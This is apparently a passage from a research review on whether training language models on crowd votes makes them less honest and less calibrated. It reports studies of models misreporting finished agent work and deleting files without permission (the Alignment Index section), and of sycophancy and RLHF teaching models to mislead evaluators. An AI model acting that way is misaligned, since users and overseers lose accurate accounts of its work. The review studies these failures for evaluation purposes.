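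Meanwhile, models improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would have won about 78% of comparisons with one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 arena points. Yet across all battles, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Models later seem to have improved faster than voters' expectations rose. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by an Arena employee, reports that the share in battles between the top 25 models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 9% in 2026. On prompts from experts, the share fell less in medicine, finance and law than in mathematics and physics. If voters have continued to become stricter, these figures understate how much the answers have improved.

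Rising standards do little harm to a ranking that uses only the choice between two answers. They matter more to a developer who uses "both are bad" votes to teach a model what counts as an acceptable answer, since the same answer might pass in 2023 and fail in 2024. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the arena and measuring how votes on them drift over time. When they estimated this drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

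### Whose judgement should count?

Defenders of crowd votes can reply that experts disagree with each other too. The experts on MultiPref and those who read research reports did, and nine specialists in Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, differed widely in how they scored business proposals. Without any examples, a language model predicted one specialist's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Lin and colleagues then adapted the model to each specialist. Including the specialist's own scoring criteria along with professional background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for only one. Lin and colleagues suspect that experts rely on knowledge they cannot easily put into words, but the specialists wrote down their criteria after scoring and may have misremembered their reasons.

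This argument works for questions of taste and professional judgement, but it does not excuse a vote for a false statement about a cake pan, which any expert or careful amateur would reject after a short calculation. How much experts disagree also depends on the subject, and they agree quite well on whether a response soothes someone.

Another defence of crowd votes is that users know best what they want. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this. On six of their questions, ratings from the people who had asked for support agreed more closely with the crowdworkers' ratings than with the experts' (median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. Still, it makes sense to ask the reader before an expert whether a reply made the reader feel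 understood.

Arena voters have a similar advantage because they judge answers to their own prompts, while the experts in the LMSYS check had to guess what someone else wanted. A visitor who asks for a birthday poem knows the recipient, so no expert can overrule the visitor's choice between two poems. But a visitor who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together wants a true answer and usually cannot tell which of two answers is true, so the vote can be wrong even by the visitor's own standards.

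A developer could therefore use casual votes on poems, emails and stories as they are, but have experts rejudge answers about medicine or law before training on them.

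## Does optimising for approval make models less honest?

An expert who rechecks an answer about two medicines can tell a developer that it is wrong. Whether it was also dishonest depends on what the model had reason to believe, which neither the vote nor the correction shows. The worry that crowd votes make models dishonest combines three claims: that voters reward dishonest answers, that training on their votes makes a model less honest, and that the most popular models are less honest than others. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, voters might reward flattery so slightly that a developer could correct for it before training, and a popular model might be dishonest for reasons unrelated to votes.

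### What voters reward

The clearest evidence from an arena concerns citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with models that search the web, and about 12,000 votes on them. Answers with more citations tended to win. When the researchers checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in the answers, they found that irrelevant citations helped an answer about as much as supporting ones did, so many voters probably trusted links they had not opened.

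A citation of this kind falsely implies that a source supports a statement. The finding is a correlation, though, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough. A model can cite the wrong page by mistake. Voters rewarded misleading citations, but their votes do not show that the models had reason to know the citations were misleading.

The best evidence on false statements in general is an audit that Arena published in July 2026, which covered more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Arena's software split each answer into single claims and kept those checkable on the web. Search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. By these estimates, about 87% of the claims in text answers and 89% in search answers were true.

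Arena found a weak positive correlation between a model's factuality and its popularity, and called the two "largely orthogonal". So voters generally leave falsehood unpenalised rather than rewarding it, roughly as one would expect of people who rarely check facts.

Crowd votes can also encourage false statements indirectly, because voters favour longer answers. Text answers contained five checkable claims on average. If 13% of claims are false, an answer with five claims contains 0.65 false ones on average. A developer who lengthened answers to ten claims to win votes would double that to 1.3, even if the share of true claims stayed the same. Arena's factuality score would not reflect the increase, because it uses the average truth of an answer's claims.

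Most evidence on flattery comes from outside arenas. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the better one. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed, then fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from those descriptions. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, although workers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

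The later tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by Liu found no such preference for flattery, but a voter who has made a mistake may see nothing wrong with an answer that accepts the mistake without pointing it out.

### What training does with those tastes

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model to score several replies to a user who believed each one. The sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It beat a correction with a helpful explanation much less often, but still did so about 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

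Two kinds of sycophancy became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed. A developer who stopped using people's preferences would not get rid of the problem.

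In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. Their models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct. In some of the reading experiments, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, although it was correct no more often. The share of wrong results that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

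Those figures are no longer strong evidence. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code in 2025 and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original result. They did not dispute the general idea that human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead the people who judge it.

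In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary DPO to further train seven open models that already worked as assistants. The preference pairs came from Skywork, which combines human and model judgements. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. The last column shows F-DPO, their proposed remedy, which modifies DPO to take account of whether answers are true.

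| Model | Hallucination rate before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to preference training that rewards fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. But the average rate barely changed, from 22.0% to 22.1%, because Qwen3-8B's rate fell by 12 points. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test prompts. With so few prompts, only the increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B and the decrease for Qwen3-8B are clearly larger than chance. Ordinary preference training therefore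 seems to make some models less accurate and others more accurate, perhaps depending on how much they hallucinated before.

A hallucination rate measures mistakes rather than lies. RSI Arena is still the most direct test of honesty after training on arena votes, and its MASK scores showed no clear decline.

Together, the experiments support the claim that preference training makes a model less honest when its reward favours dishonest answers. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured sycophantic answers on only a minority of questions.

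### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training for approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had tried to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

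The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest addition to the reward could have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.2 from a flattering answer's score, the thumbs ratings add 0.3, and β is 0.1. If a model starts by flattering users in 10% of its answers, training on the main reward alone would reduce that to 1.5%. Training on both rewards would raise it to 23%, because flattery would have a net advantage of 0.1 even though the main reward still penalises it as much as before.

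OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

The signal in this case was thumbs ratings from users of a product, not arena votes. A thumbs rating judges a single answer, often in a long or personal conversation. An arena visitor sees two answers, so if one accepts a mistake and the other corrects it, the visitor at least learns that there is something to check. Arena votes may therefore reward flattery less than thumbs ratings do. Short arena prompts also give a model less chance to encourage someone's anger over many turns.

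In both cases, the person who wrote the prompt decides whether the answer was good, usually before finding out whether the advice worked. A developer who has trained a model for approval cannot discover the harm by asking whether users approve of it. OpenAI's live comparison failed for this reason, and an arena score has the same weakness as a final check.

### Are the most popular models less honest?

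In its factuality audit, Arena recalculated the ranking with different weights on votes and factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. This would happen even if those models were more truthful than average, so it doesn't show that popular models are less truthful.

Suppose the correlation between popularity and factuality is 0.2. A model whose popularity is two standard deviations above average would then, on average, have a factuality score only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Its combined score would fall as weight moved from votes to factuality, even though it would make fewer false claims than a typical model. The same pattern appears at the top of a ranking for any two weakly correlated qualities.

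Differences between companies are more informative. When factuality was given more weight, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models held steady or rose, while those of Claude and Gemini models held steady or fell. Scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Nearly every company's models became more popular over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models were still its most accurate. Companies evidently gained votes without making their models more truthful, but OpenAI's record shows that popularity and truthfulness can rise together.

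Giskard, the AI testing company behind the Phare test, has pointed out that the models at the top of LMArena are not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination. This is compatible with the weak positive correlation that Arena found a year later, and it does not mean that popular models hallucinate more.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user's confidence makes models more likely to accept falsehoods. They gave 17 leading models false or controversial claims in English, French and Spanish, each phrased at three levels of confidence, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether the model had rejected the claim or expressed doubt. Ten of the 17 models did significantly worse when the user sounded sure, with accuracy dropping by up to 15%. The other seven showed no significant effect,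 so a popular assistant does not have to become less accurate when a user sounds confident.

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied the instructions that models received before each question. When told to give short answers, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. A model needs enough words to explain why a question rests on a false premise. Voters' preference for long answers could therefore make models more honest in some conversations, even while it adds false details in others. Phare did not compare models before and after preference training, so its results cannot show whether that training caused the sycophancy.

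### Grok 4.1

The change from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 comes closer to showing honesty falling as popularity rises. When xAI launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025, its two versions took the top two places in the text arena, while its predecessor ranked 33rd. xAI published results for both generations on MASK and on a test of whether a model changes its answer to suit the user.

| Model | Place in the arena | Dishonest answers on MASK | Sycophantic answers |
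|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 33rd | 43% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 with thinking | 1st | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 without thinking | 2nd | 46% | 23% |

Both versions show a large rise in sycophancy and a smaller rise in dishonesty. If xAI used all 1,000 MASK examples, the 6-point increase in dishonesty is probably real, but the 3-point increase could be chance. The thinking version's dishonesty rate of 49% was also just below the 50% limit in xAI's own risk framework.

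Independent data from Arena's later audit support the comparison. Arena found Grok 4 solidly factual but wrote that the 4.1 series had "heavily regressed in factuality". At launch, xAI had reported that Grok 4.1 hallucinated less than before, but it had compared it with Grok 4 Fast, a smaller and cheaper model.

This is good evidence that a company can gain many places while its model becomes more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that votes caused the sycophancy. xAI said it had trained Grok 4.1's style, personality and helpfulness with other AI models as judges, so the immediate reward did not come from arena visitors. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges can favour flattery more than people do. xAI also changed other things between the two models.

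The later Grok models do not settle the question either. Grok 4.20, 4.3 and 4.5 all recovered some factuality, but Arena described only Grok 4.3 as far less popular. If there were a simple trade-off between votes and truth, all three would have lost popularity.

Comparisons across companies are harder still, because models differ in size and knowledge. Ren and colleagues found with MASK that larger models knew more facts but were not more honest. A large model may win votes for its knowledge and lie as often as a small one, without the votes and the lying being connected.

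### Correcting the votes before training

A developer can train on votes but change the ones that reward false answers. F-DPO, the method from Chaduvula and colleagues, only needs each answer to be labelled as factual or hallucinated. In their example, a person comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia might prefer a confident, well-phrased answer that names Sydney to a bare "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then train the model to answer Sydney.

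F-DPO first reverses every pair in which the preferred answer is false and the other is true, so Canberra becomes the winner. It leaves the order alone when both answers are true or both are false. It then puts more pressure on the pairs where truth made the difference, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ × Δh))

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and m measures how far training has moved the model towards the winning answer and away from the losing one. Δh is 1 if the winner is true and the loser false, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set λ, the extra margin, to 100.

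With β at 0.1, an ordinary pair's effect on the model falls to 0.7% of the maximum by the time m reaches 50, while a pair with one true and one false answer still has 99% of the maximum effect. Training therefore keeps separating true answers from false ones long after it has almost stopped adjusting the model on matters of taste.

With F-DPO, the average hallucination rate across the seven models fell to 11.6%, about half the rate after ordinary DPO. All seven models hallucinated less than with DPO, and six also hallucinated less than before either kind of training. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6%.

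GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Many of the false answers were also artificial, because the researchers had a language model insert plausible errors into correct text. Results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with fixed correct answers, are more reassuring. Qwen2.5-14B chose the one correct answer on 58.5% of questions after F-DPO, up from 50.0%. The main drawback Chaduvula and colleagues report is that Qwen3-8B, the model whose hallucinations fell most, became slightly less helpful.

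Arena could supply the data to try this method with real votes, since for tens of thousands of battles it has both the votes and estimates of whether the answers are true. It has already trained image models in a similar way. In October 2026 it described a method that combines people's preferences with written criteria, and used 5 million of its votes to bring the open model FLUX.2-dev to second place among image generators. For a chatbot, one criterion could be whether the answer is true.

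Accuracy labels cover only part of honesty. A model trained with F-DPO could become more accurate and still lie when a user asks it to write a misleading press release.

### Putting factuality into the ranking

Developers who pursue an arena score will also respond to how it is calculated. Since July 2026, visitors to Arena's site have been able to switch on a ranking that combines votes with factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines factuality as a claim being true according to credible sources on the internet. The standard ranking still depends on votes alone.

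For each audited battle, Arena averages the estimated probability that each side's claims are true. The gap between the averages produces a result between 0 and 1, in place of a vote. The software then looks for the scores that best explain both kinds of result:

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality results

The default value of w is 0.25. If both kinds of result were equally informative, a model 50 points above average with voters and 100 points below average on factuality would score about 12 points above average overall.

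In a battle, a model that makes no checkable claims ties on factuality if its opponent's claims are mostly true and wins if they are mostly false. This avoids punishing a model for admitting that it does not know. Arena relies on voters to mark down models that decline to answer too often.

The rule also lets a developer raise the score without making the model more truthful. The software skips opinions, ambiguous statements and fiction, so a developer could train a model to replace checkable statements with vague ones. Voters might object if the answers became empty, but research on vagueness gives little reason to expect they would always notice.

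### Judging agents by what they did

It is easier to establish what a model believes when it reports on its own work as an agent than when it answers a question about history, because the record of the session shows what it did. An agent that ran no tests and then writes that all tests passed had evidence that its claim was false. Whatever the reason for the false report, it meets the definition of dishonesty much more clearly than a wrong date in a history answer does.

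Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which agents worked on real users' tasks. It covers unrequested actions, false attributions and "deceptive completion", Arena's term for false reports of finished work. Even leading models deleted files without permission or reported checks they never carried out.

Arena lists the index among its agent rankings, and the method it introduced for those does without votes between two answers. According to Arena, the site randomly assigns one model to direct the agent in each session. Software then extracts signals from the session, such as whether the agent called a tool that does not exist. A model's effect on a signal is:

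effect = average result with this model − average result across all models

Each model normally has equal weight in the second average. If agents falsely reported completion in 3% of sessions on average and one model did so in 2%, that model would get credit for a 1-percentage-point improvement. The random assignment matters because users who chose their own models might give the hardest jobs to the best ones, which would then fail more often. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions.

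Some of the original signals in the general agent ranking still depended on user approval, including a button for marking a task as successful and a count of praise against complaints. Arena found that agents occasionally left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who does not notice cannot complain, and might well mark the task as successful. Arena also observed that agents that pushed back against a user rarely held their position under further pressure, so sycophancy occurs in agent tasks as well as in chat.

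Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first alignment ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家. By contrast, Arena's July audit had found that voters generally preferred Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. The companies released new models between the audit and the ranking, which may explain some of the difference.

The order was different again for real coding work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 second among 69 models. Two of the models that scored highest for alignment ranked lower, with GPT-6.1 Sol 13th and Grok 4.7 outside the top 15. The index combines task completion with praise, complaints and responses to correction, so it is not a vote ranking either. An agent can evidently be good at coding and pleasing to work with without being among the best at reporting honestly on what it did.

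Small differences in the alignment ranking may be due to chance. If the site divided the 90,000 sessions evenly among the 27 models, each model had about 3,300. That is enough to distinguish a model that deceives users in 1% of sessions from one that does so in 2%, but not reliably from one that does so in 1.5%.

Arena also found that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next. The companies were competing for votes throughout that time, so any pressure from voters towards dishonesty was too weak to outweigh the companies' other training. The index could also become a training target. A developer could lower the rate of deceptive completion by teaching agents to check their work before reporting on it, or to write final reports too vague to be false.

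## Does optimising for votes make models less calibrated?

An agent can report honestly on its work and still be poorly calibrated because it is too sure that the result is correct. If Surge is right that arena voters favour confidence over accuracy, training on their votes should make overconfidence worse. Testing this is complicated because a model can express confidence in several ways.

### Probabilities, percentages and wording

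A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can measure how much probability it puts on each option of a multiple-choice question. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a score. Chatbot users normally see only the model's wording, such as "I'm certain" or "perhaps". Training can change one of these three expressions of confidence without changing the others.

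In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 Americans questions about obscure capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was either confident or a plain statement such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. A model can therefore sound confident just by not expressing uncertainty.

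The system's overconfidence had lasting effects in a longer version of the game. Participants who saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds averaged 86% in the later rounds, even though the system was by then well calibrated. Another group, which had seen five correct answers with needless hedges, averaged 98%.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

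ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. If it also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, those answers have no gap, and the ECE across all 200 falls to 0.10.

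ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it depends on the number of bins. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. But in this measure, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that guesses at random among four options with 25% confidence, which has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often add a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. At a value of 0.5, confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

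### Why votes could reward false confidence

A voter who cannot check two answers may choose the one that sounds surer, whether or not it is right. Suppose confident wording wins 60% of votes against hedged wording, for right and wrong answers alike. Before training, a model sounds sure in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so hedged wording is a useful warning. Preference optimisation with β at 0.1, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the odds of confident wording by about 58. The model then sounds sure in 99.6% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones, so readers seldom get a warning when an answer is wrong.

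A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. One such rule is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. For a claim that is true 70% of the time, the expected loss is:

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

If a model is right 70% of the time, its expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.21 when it states 70% confidence, 0.25 when it states 90%, and 0.30 when it claims certainty. A voter who rewards certainty would rank these answers in the opposite order.

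Even if voters did not prefer confident answers, preference optimisation could still damage calibration, because it turns mild preferences into near-certain ones. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this second explanation. It compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO on Qwen3-4B, using identical data. No voters took part. In the DPO pairs for classification tasks, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label. Supervised fine-tuning produced good calibration, but DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Some of the damage therefore comes from the training method, and more careful voters would not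 prevent it.

### Do people prefer confident answers?

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from an arena. It studied 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena from the summer of 2024, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which of two answers showed a trait more, then comparing the labels with the votes. Its measure of strength, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the two answers.

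| The answer... | Strength of voters' preference |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is longer | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |

If every pair had differed in confidence, a strength of 0.10 would mean the more confident answer won 55% of the time. If only half the pairs had differed, it would have won 60% of those. Voters favoured confidence about as much as accuracy, so these votes do not support Surge's claim that confidence beats accuracy. These are correlations, though, and a model that has the right answer may also sound more confident. Gemini may also have judged some wrong answers correct because they sounded confident.

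Findeis and colleagues also compared the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta customised for voters with the released version. The customised model gave the longer response in nearly every pair (0.97) but was only slightly less inclined to admit limitations (−0.03). The customisation changed length and enthusiasm much more than expressions of doubt.

Earlier studies used paid annotators and existing datasets instead of arena votes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and had crowdworkers look for errors. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found through careful checking, and they missed more in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although the researchers could not tell which influenced the other.

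Zhou and colleagues found a bias against hedging, but no preference for emphatic certainty, in four preference datasets, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Readers treat plain statements as confident, so penalising hedges alone is enough to make a model sound too sure.

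A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger bias. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements would mean that the plain one wins 99.7% of the time. The test texts contained only an opening such as "I think it's", so the bias may be smaller on complete answers.

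Reward models also favour answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models had probably never learned that a low score suits a wrong answer.

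### Calibration before and after training

Nobody seems to have measured expected calibration error (ECE) in the same model before and after training it on arena votes alone. RSI Arena came closest by reporting scores on AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong guesses, and the scores showed no clear trend. The other evidence comes from paid annotators, artificial rewards, or companies' complete post-training, and companies rarely disclose all the data they use for that.

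The best-known early result is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the probabilities the base model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were correct, and post-training made the match significantly worse. OpenAI's post-training used both choices by human labellers and rewards from automatic classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of people's preferences.

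Other early results were less alarming. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment called temperature scaling largely fixed this. The adjustment divided the model's log-odds by 2.5, which turns a probability of 97% into 80%. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that supervised instruction tuning caused most of the miscalibration and that human-feedback training afterwards added little.

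Zhou and colleagues compared the wording that models from different training stages of OpenAI's GPT-3 family used to express certainty. When asked for expressions of certainty, the base model and the supervised version used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases.

Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning from a reward model. They conclude that calibration got worse, but the results in their table are mixed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 tests for Llama3-8B and rose in most tests for Mistral-7B. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that its average stated confidence was about 98% before training and almost 100% afterwards. The model was no more cautious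 after training, so its ECE fell because it was right more often.

Rewarding sycophancy did not clearly harm calibration either. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that doing so raised Qwen3-8B's ECE by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

The largest recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers post-training as a whole. It tested five base models and their post-trained versions on roughly 22,000 trivia questions, and used the average probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence in that answer.

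| Model | ECE | Accuracy | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 |

Confident mistakes became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. They also became harder to detect by asking the same question again. Disagreement among repeated answers helped to identify wrong ones in base models (AUROC 0.78), but was barely better than guessing in post-trained models (0.51).

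Some of the increase in ECE comes from the 8 to 11 point drop in accuracy, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. When Huang, Li and colleagues removed the chat format from three post-trained models, 49% to 85% of the extra confident mistakes disappeared. They attribute most of the problem to changes in the models' weights, but by these figures the format was at least as important. One possible reason, cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

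### Calibration of current models

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and reported that none of the models it tested was well calibrated. But GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 when it gave its highest confidence rating.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in almost all its answers but was right about 82% of the time. That accuracy figure is based on 123 answers and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap is too wide to be chance. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

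Arena's July 2026 audit found that voters generally preferred Anthropic's models to OpenAI's, and the Anthropic model was also the better calibrated one here. This is the opposite of what we would expect if popularity by itself caused overconfidence. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company can compete for votes without its models becoming badly overconfident.

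A model's stated confidence can help rank its answers even when the percentages are unreliable. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the remaining 87. In about 71% of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the model had given the resolved one a higher chance (AUROC 0.714).

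### Are ordinary benchmarks to blame?

Benchmark scoring, like voting, can encourage overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting doubt earns none. Developers who train for such benchmarks therefore teach their models to guess.

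Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how existing benchmarks score answers rather than adding more hallucination tests. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

This explains well why models guess instead of declining to answer, but it explains overconfident wording less well. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives "I think it's Canberra" and "It's definitely Canberra" the same score, so it doesn't reward dropping the hedge, whereas a voter who dislikes doubt does.

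Arena votes also discourage models from saying "I don't know". Findeis and colleagues measured a preference of −0.05 for admissions of uncertainty, the same as for refusals. A developer who fixed the benchmarks but kept training on raw votes would still have an incentive to make models guess. Comparing the effects of votes and benchmarks properly would take at least four versions of one model, one for each combination of training with or without votes and with or without a penalty for wrong guesses.

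### Restoring calibration and what it costs

The easiest remedy is temperature scaling, which rescales the probabilities that researchers or software read from a model. The model loses no votes if the developer leaves its answers unchanged, but the scaling does not help a user who sees only the wording of those answers.

Xiao and colleagues instead chose four preference-optimised models for their poor calibration and trained them further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They then had GPT-4 compare each retrained model's answers with the original's on AlpacaEval, and also ran ArenaHard.

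| Model | ECE before → after | Win rate against original | ArenaHard before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 → 0.024 | 51.7% | 44.6 → 45.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 46.5% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 62.5% | 19.4 → 19.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 47.0% | 18.9 → 18.3 |

The training lowered preference scores little, if at all. Two models lost slightly more often than they won, by about as much as the margin of error for 805 questions. Calibration also improved on a test from outside the training data. But all the calibration tests were multiple-choice questions that models answered with a single letter. The training may have had little effect on how the models write to users, which would also explain why their preference scores barely changed.

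Too much training can also make calibration worse. In a second version that taught the models more of the subject matter, Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024.

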